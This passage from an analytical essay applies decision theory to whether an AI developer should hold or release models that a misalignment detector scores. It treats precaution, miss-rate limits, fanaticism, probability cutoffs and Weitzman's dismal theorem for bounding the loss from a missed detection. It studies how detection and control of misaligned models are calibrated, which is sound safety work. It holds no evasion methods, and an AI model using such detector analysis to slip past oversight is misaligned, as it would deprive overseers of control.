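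Delaney proves that a clinician who is averse to this kind of ambiguity should treat sooner, even if she doesn't expect the patient to do well, because further signals are worth less to her. But Delaney also finds that this strategy harms patients, and proposes that the clinician investigate how reliable the signal is before treating anyone, using a sequential test that weighs the burden of learning more against the harm of a wrong decision.

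For an AI developer, the effect of a worst-case rule depends on what it would do without the second test. If the developer fears that the test's error rate could be 30%, the rule will lead it to release the model at once when *L* is 50*C* and to abandon the model when *L* is 1,000*C*. A developer that is cautious about the test may therefore release the model without running the test.

### A fixed limit on misses

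All these calculations use *L*, so a developer who can't estimate it could instead limit the miss rate directly and accept whatever false-trigger rate results. One reason for extra precaution that Persson (2016) gives in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* is that false negatives are worse than false positives. For a misaligned model, a false negative is a missed detection. Hypothesis testing conventionally caps the type I error rate, but limiting the miss rate caps the type II error rate instead.

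In the running example, a miss rate of at most 0.1% requires a threshold of −0.09, at which the developer holds about 54% of aligned models. The developer needs only the scores of misaligned models to find this threshold, not the prior, *C* or *L*. The limit is also easy to write into a regulation, but a developer may be unable to show that its detector meets it.

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree, with implicit trade-offs. For each limit on misses, the table shows the trade-off and the value of *L* at which the standard rule would give the same threshold.

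| Highest miss rate allowed | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Implied *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 1,200*C* |
| 0.1% | −0.09 | 54% | 12,000*C* |
| 0.01% | −0.72 | 76% | 77,000*C* |
| 0.001% | −1.26 | 90% | 400,000*C* |

A round-number limit on misses therefore implies a value for *L*, just as a customary false-trigger rate does. A limit of 0.1% implies that a missed detection is about 12,000 times worse than a needless delay.

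A fixed limit on the miss rate also doesn't account for how common misalignment is. With a 1% prior and a 0.1% miss rate, the developer releases, on average, one misaligned model for every 100,000 models it tests. If the prior rose to 10%, it would release one for every 10,000. A developer who wants to control the accumulated risk should therefore limit *p* × *m*, the probability that a tested model is both misaligned and released, but that again requires a prior.

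The share of aligned models that a developer must hold under the limit depends heavily on the detector. If the average scores of aligned and misaligned models were two standard deviations apart instead of three, the 0.1% limit would require the developer to hold 86% of aligned models. If they were four apart, the developer would have to hold only 18%. The limit therefore gives developers a strong reason to build better detectors, but it does not allow a higher miss rate when a poor detector would require holding an unreasonable share of aligned models.

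### When holding a model could also be catastrophic

Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A developer who holds back an aligned model might withhold the tool that would have stopped a pandemic. If a possible catastrophe is enough to forbid releasing a model, it is also enough to forbid holding it back.

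Steel treats this as half of a dilemma. Weak precaution is only the claim that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, which critics call trivial. Strong precaution can support both adopting and rejecting the same measure. He argues that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence that the precaution causes harm may reach that level too. He also doesn't accept the reply that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than providing benefits. A government acts when it enacts a regulation, so its duty to avoid harm would count against the regulation.

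Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction because it applies only when the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. If a hold might cause many deaths, the rule doesn't apply. But Steel thinks this leaves the rule open to the objection that it is trivial, since critics say real policy decisions usually involve difficult trade-offs.

Taleb and colleagues reply that most of the supposed counterexamples involve local harm. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the mistake doesn't spread. Taleb and colleagues also distrust measures that add something new to prevent a disaster, because the side effects may create the risk the measure was meant to avoid. They would rather remove the source of danger. They compare the argument that genetically modified crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and point to other ways of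 reducing hunger.

On this view, holding a model is better than releasing it, even when the model is expected to provide protection, because holding it adds nothing to the world. This is persuasive if the world without the model is reasonably safe. Taleb and colleagues trust nature because it has survived billions of years of small variations. A world in which other companies are releasing powerful models has no such record, and holding one model doesn't remove the danger from the rest. If ruin is possible whether or not the developer releases the model, the developer can't use their rule to choose between the two.

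Steel's consistency requirement can handle some of these cases. Suppose release has a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hold has a 0.02% chance of allowing one that the model would have prevented. A rule against any action with at least a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would forbid both. A rule with a limit of 0.03% would forbid only release, so the developer could consistently justify a hold. The expected-loss rule also recommends a hold if the two catastrophes are equally bad.

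Suppose that the catastrophe the model could prevent is ten times worse than the one it could cause. The 0.03% limit still forbids only release. But a rule with a limit of 0.01% that applies only to the larger catastrophe forbids only the hold. Both rules are consistent but give opposite answers, so consistency alone isn't enough to choose between them. The expected-loss rule would favour release, because a 0.02% chance of the larger catastrophe carries four times the expected loss of a 0.05% chance of the smaller one. To use expected loss to choose between the two precautionary rules, the developer would need the estimates of size and probability that it had hoped to do without.

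## The case against letting tiny probabilities decide

With *L* at 500,000*C*, a developer using the expected-loss rule holds any model whose posterior is above about 2 in a million. In the running example, about 40% of aligned models have posteriors between that figure and 1 in 10,000. If the developer instead released every model in that range, it would release about 390,000 more aligned models and 12 more misaligned ones per million tested. Holding them has the lower expected loss, because the loss from 12 missed detections would be about 6,000,000*C*, compared with about 390,000*C* from holding the aligned models. But each of these models is almost certainly aligned, and many people think that a risk so small shouldn't determine any decision.

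### When a hold is fanatical

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough outcome should decide a choice, however small its probability. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines a version for losses. For any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is a finite loss *y* so large that it is better to suffer *x* for certain than to face a probability *p* of *y*. For a misalignment detector, *x* is the false-trigger cost, *y* is the missed-detection loss and *p* is the posterior probability of misalignment.

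The expected-loss rule is fanatical in this sense if *L* can be arbitrarily large, because at any posterior *q* the developer should hold the model once *L* exceeds about *C/q*. In the running example, a model would have to score about −6.2 to bring its posterior down to one in a trillion, and only about 1 in 3 billion aligned models would score that low. If *L* were more than a trillion times *C*, the developer would hold even those. The result is over-triggering, in which the developer holds nearly every model, however low it scores.

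A developer can hold many models without being fanatical, because fanaticism depends on how low the posterior is when the developer starts to hold them. Suppose half of all models are misaligned and *L* is only 100*C*. The developer then holds 51% of aligned models, about the same share as with a 1% prior and an *L* of 10,000*C*, but it never holds a model with a posterior below 1 in 101. In an everyday example from Russell, Kayla has a cough that is very probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party because she might have Covid and her grandfather will be there. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still agree with Kayla's choice.

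### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) contains the best-known example of fanaticism. In this dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word, so the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. Because Pascal maximises expected utility, he hands over the wallet.

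According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the name comes from an earlier blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. That version is closer to the developer's problem, because if the developer accepts any claim about the size of *L*, anyone who wants a model held can get their way by naming a larger loss.

One reply is that larger claims deserve less belief. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal reasons this way early in Bostrom's dialogue, and that the mugger doesn't object. Pascal gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000.

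Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. In the lognormal example, losses above 10¹²*C* contribute less than 0.01% of the mean, so the developer can almost ignore claims of that size, but it can't if the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. Even with the lognormal, the developer acts on posterior probabilities of a few in a million.

### Cutoffs and caps

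A more direct remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, as Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. A summary of Petra Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities describes discounting them as a protection against Pascal's mugging. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses one of the decision theories in a tool that helps donors divide their giving.

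Suppose the developer ignores any posterior below a cutoff *e*. It releases every model below *e*, because it counts the expected loss from release as zero. At or above *e* it applies the standard rule, and holds if *q* is at least *C*/(*C* + *L*). When *L* is large, that figure is smaller than *e*, so the developer holds exactly those models with a posterior of at least *e*. The standard rule gives the same threshold for a known loss that satisfies

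*C* / (*C* + *L*) = *e*, or *L* = *C*(1 − *e*)/*e* ≈ *C/e*.

In this problem, then, ignoring posteriors below *e* has the same effect as capping *L* at about *C/e*.

| Cutoff *e* | Equivalent cap on *L* | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99*C* | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000*C* | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000*C* | −0.04 | 52% | 0.12% |
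| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000*C* | −0.81 | 79% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000*C* | −1.57 | 94% | 0.00024% |

With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the developer holds 52% of aligned models whether it believes *L* is 500,000*C* or a trillion *C*. This prevents over-triggering, but the developer has in effect chosen a maximum loss without giving any reason to think losses won't exceed it.

Others limit utility instead, so that beyond some point a larger loss hardly counts as worse. If the developer knows *L* and counts no loss as worse than 10,000*C*, its threshold is the same as with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. If *L* follows the lognormal distribution, the developer applies the limit to each possible loss before averaging, which lowers the average to about 6,300*C* and the false-trigger rate to 45%.

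The two remedies can lead to different choices in other decisions. Suppose a model with a 1% posterior is already in wide use, recalling it would cost 1,000*C*, and *L* is 500,000*C*. With the cutoff, the developer counts the full expected loss of 5,000*C* and recalls the model. With the limit on utility, the expected loss is only 100*C*, so the developer leaves the model in use.

### Where a cutoff goes wrong

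Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. According to Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, Smith argues that people have limited time and computing power, so no decision rule can require infinite precision. A rule that lets us ignore events with zero probability must therefore also let us ignore events with probabilities very close to zero.

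Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below *e*, we may also ignore those below 2*e*, then 3*e*, and eventually every probability. He adds that Smith prefers a version that, when a choice has finitely many outcomes, sets the cutoff below the probability of the least likely one. That version would never let a developer ignore misalignment.

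Doubt about a very small estimate can be a reason to raise it rather than round it down. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the detector's scores carry no information, a model with a 1% prior probability of misalignment has a posterior of at least about 1 in 100,000, however low it scores.

Whether a danger falls below a cutoff also depends on how the developer describes it. Suppose a release has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which could happen in ten equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so a developer who applies a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 to each separately will ignore them all.

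Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a fix called tail discounting. The decision maker ranks the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a total probability of *e* at each end, and averages the rest, using the extremes only to break ties. Dividing the catastrophe into ten kinds then doesn't change the result.

But the developer must still decide what counts as an outcome. If every missed detection causes a loss of exactly 500,000*C*, tail discounting gives almost the same threshold as the simple cutoff. If the loss could be any value in the lognormal distribution, tail discounting also removes the largest possible losses, so the developer holds only models with a posterior above about 1 in 3,600, and the false-trigger rate falls from 52% to 38%.

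Near the cutoff, tiny differences in probability matter more than enormous differences in loss. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of misalignment of 0.99 in 10,000 and would cause a loss of 1,000,000,000*C* if misaligned. Another has a posterior of 1.01 in 10,000 and would cause a loss of 20,000*C*. With a simple cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the developer releases the first model, at an expected loss of 99,000*C*, and holds the second to avoid an expected loss of about 2*C*. Beckstead and Thomas don't consider such a view tenable for losses.

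A developer who ignores a possibility also has no reason to insure against it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who exclude an improbable state will refuse every bet on it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20,000 posterior probability of being misaligned, and monitoring it after release would prevent a loss of 500,000*C* if it were. The monitoring would be worth up to 25*C* on average, but a developer using the cutoff wouldn't pay even 0.01*C* for it.

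Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like fanatical ones or to cyclic preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with context doesn't avoid this problem.

### Which decisions to group together

Small risks accumulate over many releases, as the section on precaution showed. If a developer releases 10,000 models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 63%. A developer that ignores probabilities below a cutoff can therefore ignore the risk from each release but not the risk from all of them together. As with minimax regret, the decision depends on how many models the developer considers together.

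Suppose the developer sets its threshold in advance and ignores the chance of releasing any misaligned model from a batch if that chance is below 1 in 10,000. It will choose the least strict threshold that keeps the chance below the cutoff, unless an even less strict one has a lower expected loss with the risk counted in full. The table shows the result with the usual 1% prior and an *L* of 500,000*C*.

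| Models in the batch | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

In the largest batch, the developer does best to count the risk in full, so it returns to the expected-loss rule's threshold. The models, the detector and the possible losses are the same in every row, so a developer could release more models by deciding on them one at a time. It could also divide a single release into stages. If a full release had a 0.5% chance of ending in catastrophe, each of 100 stages might add only 0.005%, which is below the cutoff.

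Grouping has the opposite effect on a limited utility. Suppose the developer counts no total loss as worse than 10,000*C* and considers 10,000 models, each with a posterior of 1 in 10,000. Considered one at a time, each model is almost exactly on the borderline between being held and being released. But holding them all means a loss of 10,000*C*, while releasing them all has a 63% chance of a loss that counts as 10,000*C*, or about 6,300*C* on average, so the developer releases them.

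Monton uses a small group because people make only a limited number of decisions, which is the objection already raised to the long-run defence of expected utility. A developer who holds 30 models, each with a posterior of 1 in 100,000, has a 99.97% chance of having held only aligned ones. Wilkinson answers that this argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions. A policy that rarely helps any one person may still help the world. This reply is persuasive for AI, because the people harmed by a missed detection are no better off if each developer made only a few decisions. It doesn't settle whether the right group is one company's releases, one year's or everyone's.

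### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that needs neither a cutoff nor a limit on utility. The decision maker must reject stochastically dominated options but may choose freely among the rest. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely.

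When the decision is considered alone, neither holding nor releasing a model dominates the other. Release is more likely than holding to cause no loss, but only release can cause a loss of *L*, so the developer may do either.

Tarsney's main result is that this changes when the decision maker is very uncertain about how good or bad everything else in the world is. This background uncertainty spreads out the possible totals, so a certain loss of *C* barely changes the chance of reaching any given total, while a small chance of a huge loss can change it more. Wilkinson considers the case where the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical curve with very heavy tails. Its scale is the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies. Applied to losses, his condition for holding to dominate release is that the scale is at least *C/q*, provided *L* is large enough.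 For a model with a posterior of 1 in 10,000 and an *L* of 500,000*C*, holding dominates release once the scale reaches 10,000*C*.

Wilkinson reports that Tarsney expects reasonable people to have enough background uncertainty for many choices with probabilities down to at least 1 in a billion, partly because nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are. If so, the rule would let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, but it would help the developer little, because most models that the expected-loss rule would hold at 500,000*C* have posteriors far above 1 in a billion.

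In the later *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should favour incomplete preferences, which neither require nor forbid such choices. A developer who accepted this would need another basis for choosing its threshold.

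### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas, who call fanaticism "recklessness", argue that every alternative to it has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in return for cutting the ticket's chance of working by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the man dies that night.

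To avoid that result, he must either refuse one of the trades or reject transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements leaves him with something better than he started with. Beckstead and Thomas call this refusal "timidity", because it means that no increase in the prize can make up for a slight reduction in its probability.

The same choice arises for a sequence of losses that starts with a certain loss of *C*, where each loss is ten times larger and slightly less likely than the one before. If each prospect is worse than the last, a tiny chance of an enormous loss is worse than the certain loss, and the developer should hold. A timid developer has to say that at some step, the slightly lower probability fully makes up for the loss being ten times larger.

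Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible for losses, because it makes people seek risk when the stakes are highest. A developer who treats any loss above 10,000*C* as no worse than 10,000*C* would rather take a 50% chance of losing 1,000,000*C* than lose 9,000*C* for certain.

Wilkinson presents a related dilemma. He thinks that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better, but with a limit on utility, it can. Suppose the limit is 10,000 units, a hold costs 1 unit, a missed detection costs 10,000 and the posterior is 1 in 5,000. The expected loss from release is 2 units, so the developer holds. If both costs are 100 times larger, the hold costs 100 units, but the limit keeps the expected loss from release at 2, so the developer releases. A cutoff avoids this reversal, but only by making the decision depend on tiny differences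 in probability.

He also questions the intuition behind the objection to fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If people treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a chance of a few in a million can't matter is weak evidence.

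Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with modest further assumptions, fanaticism leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain. They imagine descendants who could build an excellent society but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, which is impossible, because they can never rule it out completely. A developer who thought that misalignment might cause an infinite loss would similarly care only about the probability of that loss. If holding a model back might also cause an infinite loss, the decision would depend on a difference between two probabilities that nobody could estimate.

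### Russell's reply

Two further arguments for fanaticism concern events that the decision maker can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if fanaticism is false, the best choice can depend on what happens in distant galaxies. In Wilkinson's argument, someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance may have to take a gamble because she is uncertain how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Yet she knows that if she resolved that uncertainty, she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever she learned.

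Russell rejects both arguments as they stand. The argument about distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. He shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

Let lottery *W* produce 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities, but each possible outcome is one life smaller, so *W* dominates both. By separability, two copies of *W* must then be better than *X* and *Y* together. But Russell links *X* and *Y* with a coin toss. On heads, *X* produces 1 life and *Y* produces twice the result of *W*, minus 1. On tails, they swap. Together, *X* and *Y* always produce twice the result of *W*, the same as two copies of *W*, so they can't be worse.

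Russell concludes that the general principles behind the two arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions can still support it. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His result removes one reason to think a developer must be fanatical, but it doesn't make a cutoff or a limit on utility any easier to defend.

### Whether misalignment is a tiny probability

These arguments matter to a developer only if the probabilities are tiny. Kaur's examples for regulators assume, for illustration, a 50% or a 1% probability that a model is dangerous. Anyone who puts the probability in that range and asks for a test before release is not letting a tiny probability decide.

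Part of the dispute comes from confusing the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one person's action prevents it. Russell quotes Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. The risk itself can be large even if one donor can reduce it by only that much. Russell says people face such choices about artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics.

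The EA Forum compares working on causes of this kind to voting, where one person is also unlikely to change the result but few people see a Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* argues the other side with a mugger who has no magic powers and asks for a pint of beer, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. If realistic premises can justify that demand, realistic premises alone don't show that an argument is safe to act on.

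A developer deciding whether to release a model has far more influence over the outcome than a voter or a donor. Holding back a misaligned model prevents the loss from that release, so the probability that a hold makes a difference is the posterior probability of misalignment multiplied by the chance that releasing a misaligned model would cause harm. Before the test, with a 1% prior and a 1 in 10 chance of harm, this probability is 1 in 1,000.

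A reassuring score can make the probability of misalignment tiny. With a 1% prior, 48% of aligned models in the running example score low enough to bring that probability below 1 in 10,000. The share is 20% with a 10% prior and 77% with a 0.1% prior. If the average scores of aligned and misaligned models were two standard deviations apart instead of three, the share with a 1% prior would be only about 10%. The objection to fanaticism is therefore strongest for a developer with a low prior and an excellent detector. A developer with a poor detector may hold back just as many models, but mostly because of probabilities that few people would ignore.

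## Whether the loss has a defensible upper limit

Several of the rules so far hold back every model if *L* has no upper limit, and using a cutoff for tiny probabilities means assuming a limit without justifying it. Economists faced the same problem with climate change, and much of their debate is about whether evidence could ever establish one.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. The theorem concerns *c*, the ratio of future consumption, after climate damage, to consumption today.

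Suppose that ln *c* follows a bell curve with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation *s*. An economist starts with a prior on *s* proportional to 1/*sᵏ* and updates it on *n* observations. For any one value of *s*, a collapse in consumption is extremely unlikely. But the economist has to average over all the values of *s* that are still possible given the data, and some of these are large. The result is a Student-*t* distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the mean, with an exponent of roughly *n* + *k*.

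The last step assumes that people have constant relative risk aversion *η*, so an extra unit of consumption is worth *e* raised to the power −*η* ln *c* when consumption is *c*. As ln *c* falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of |ln *c*|. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is therefore infinite. More data make the tail fall faster, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

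Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, restates the argument in terms of the logarithm of the total welfare loss, which makes it easy to apply to *L*. The lognormal distribution in the earlier sections has a finite mean only because it fixes the standard deviation of ln *L* at 2.80. At that value the mean is 50 times the median, but at 6 it would be 66 million times. A 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 6 would add about 6.6 billion *C* to the mean, and the developer would release about one aligned model in 300,000. With a power-law prior over all possible standard deviations, the mean is infinite.

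Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the theorem's assumptions. Relative risk aversion must stay above zero as consumption approaches zero, the distribution must have an unknown scale, and the prior on that scale must have a power-law tail. A developer needs only the last two assumptions, because *L* already measures how bad an outcome is. Millner also points out a simpler way to get the same problem, which needs no statistical argument. If relative risk aversion is at least 1, any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely bad.

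### The critics

The economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, objects first to how the theorem treats near-zero consumption. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. On the theorem's assumptions, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thinks societies treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and tolerate a tiny chance of it when prevention would be ruinous.

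Nordhaus also argues that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if the tail is very heavy. In his simplified version, 1/*c* has a power-law tail, where *c* is consumption, and relative risk aversion must be at least one more than the tail's power. With a power of 3, it would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe. But he acknowledges that Weitzman applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption. That makes the tail far heavier, and the expected value is then infinite whatever the power.

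His third objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they make no difference to the choice of policy, however bad they are. Similarly, a catastrophe that another company's model would have caused anyway doesn't count toward *L*, because a hold wouldn't prevent it. Excluding such catastrophes can make *L* smaller, but it doesn't give *L* an upper limit.

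Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be heavy but puts an upper limit on the harm. He compares two distributions for warming, one with an exponential tail and one with a power-law tail, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times today's value under the exponential distribution and infinite under the power law. He then supposes that this value stops rising once warming reaches some level. If that level is 5°C, his formulas give about 10 times today's value for the exponential and 8 times for the power law, so the thinner tail justifies more spending on prevention. At 15°C the order reverses, with 13 for the exponential and 17 for the power law.

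Weitzman had already conceded that a limit removes the infinity, and he used one himself, based on what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. But he argued that the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody knows how to set. For example, with a relative risk aversion of 2, a tenfold increase in the assumed value of civilisation raises the largest possible value of an extra unit of consumption about a hundredfold.

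Estimated damage can also remain high when the possible loss is capped. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reports a study in which Simon Dietz assumed that climate change could destroy at most 99% of consumption. In a scenario where governments stabilise greenhouse gases, his mean estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $224 or $378, depending on assumptions about discounting and risk aversion. US government analysts had used the same climate model with a higher discount rate and estimated about $43.

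### Which criticisms succeed

Millner sorts the criticisms into three groups: those about policy, those about heavy tails, and those about how the theorem values very low consumption. He thinks only the third group succeeds against more general versions of the theorem.

The criticisms about policy assume that people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If a sacrifice today only changes the odds, expected welfare may be infinitely bad under every policy. The developer's choice is easier because, in the running example, a hold is certain to prevent the loss. An infinite mean loss therefore clearly implies holding everything.

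Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior on the scale instead of a power law. The prediction then no longer has a power-law tail. But if *L* is lognormal, the average is still infinite, because the mean grows as *e* raised to half the *square* of the standard deviation, faster than an exponential prior falls. The developer would need a prior that gave much less probability to large standard deviations, and some evidence for it.

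A limit on a physical quantity doesn't necessarily limit the loss either. Some critics of Weitzman argue that warming can't exceed a certain amount by any given date. Millner replies that consumption could reach zero at a temperature well below that limit. Similarly, a limit on how many copies of a model can run doesn't cap *L* unless there is also a limit on what those copies could destroy.

In Millner's view, replacing the function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad does limit the loss. The replacement is the bounded utility that the previous section discussed on philosophical grounds. He adds that a limit for each person doesn't guarantee a limit for society. If people's risk aversion varies widely enough, the sum of their losses can be infinite even though each person's loss is finite, because a very small and extremely risk-averse minority dominates the total.

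### What a cap changes

The Pareto distribution is the simplest one with a power-law tail. The probability that the loss exceeds *x* is

(minimum / *x*)*ᵃ*,

where *a* is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. If *a* is above 1, the mean is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the minimum. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

| Tail index | Mean as a multiple of the minimum | False-trigger rate if the minimum is 10,000*C* |
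|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 80% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 94% |
| 1 or below | Infinite | 100% |

Small differences in the index matter a great deal when it is near 1, but they are hard to detect from data. Even if losses followed a Pareto distribution exactly, a researcher would need at least 500 recorded losses to distinguish an index of 1.01 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence.

A cap on *L* makes its mean finite whatever the index. The next table gives the false-trigger rate for three distributions with the same median, 10,000*C*, when the developer counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap.

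| Cap on *L* | Lognormal | Pareto, index 1 | Pareto, index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000*C* | 67% | 61% | 65% |
| 1,000,000*C* | 80% | 66% | 79% |
| 10,000,000*C* | 87% | 70% | 88% |
| 100,000,000*C* | 90% | 73% | 94% |
| None | 91% | 100% | 100% |

A cap on the loss determines whether the developer can release any models if the loss follows one of the Pareto distributions, but only lowers the false-trigger rate if the loss is lognormal.

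The table supports both sides of the economists' dispute. As Pindyck found, a heavier tail doesn't always call for more caution once there is a cap. The Pareto with an index of 1 has an infinite mean without a cap, but with a cap it leads to more releases than the lognormal. Weitzman's complaint is most accurate for the heaviest tail, where the rate rises from 65% to 94% as the cap rises. Even there, the developer needs only a rough cap, because a tenfold error in the cap changes the rate by at most 14 percentage points.

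### Chance and severity

To justify a cap, it helps to separate *L* into two parts:

*L* = *r* × *S*,

where *r* is the chance that catastrophe follows the release of a misaligned model, and *S* is the average severity of the catastrophe if it happens. Lesser harms would add to *L*, but they matter little when *S* is very large. Because *r* can't exceed 1, *L* can't exceed *S*. An infinite mean therefore requires catastrophes of unlimited severity. Ignorance about what misaligned models will do can't produce one by itself.

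Economists price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the US federal government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules.

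In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI and calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the AI risk is 1% over two decades, he finds that spending 5% of output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

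For a rough estimate of *S*, suppose that a catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people alive, and value each life at $1 million, a tenth of the US figure, to allow for lower incomes in most of the world. *S* is then $8.2 quadrillion, or about 3,000,000*C* if a needless hold costs $2.7 billion. The running example's range for *L*, from 100*C* to 1,000,000*C*, corresponds to values of *r* from about 0.003% to 33%. At the full US figure, *S* would be about 30,000,000*C*, and *r* would range from about 0.0003% to 3.3%.

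This gives the worst-case rules an upper limit for their range. The minimax rule holds 97% of aligned models when *r* is 1 and *S* is 3,000,000*C*, and 99.7% when *S* is 30,000,000*C*. The limit is defensible but too high to make the minimax rule much more permissive.

The estimate also extends the method a long way. Frank asks whether we can legitimately infer the value of a life from people's behaviour at all, and whether the value of a civilisation is just the sum of the lives in it. Pindyck points out that if the world faced twelve possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of its output to avoid any one of them alone, it couldn't pay 120% to avoid them all. It would have to pay less for each, so a price based on one small risk overstates what people could pay to remove many large ones.

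Money values also depend on how much people gain from more consumption. In slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of advanced AI. The answer is 33% if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and 2% or lower if extra consumption matters less than that to people who are already rich. These answers imply that extinction is only about 2 to 49 times as bad as going without those benefits. The ratio is far below 3,000,000 because Jones compares extinction with giving up advanced AI altogether, whereas *C* is the cost of holding one model.

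### Counting future generations

Jones finds that even people who would gain little from more consumption should accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would also halve death rates. He reasons that everyone will die of something, and only the total risk of death matters. That is true for someone who cares only about people now alive. But extinction, unlike a death from cancer, also prevents the next generation from being born. Anyone who thinks those lost lives matter must set *S* above the value of the present population.

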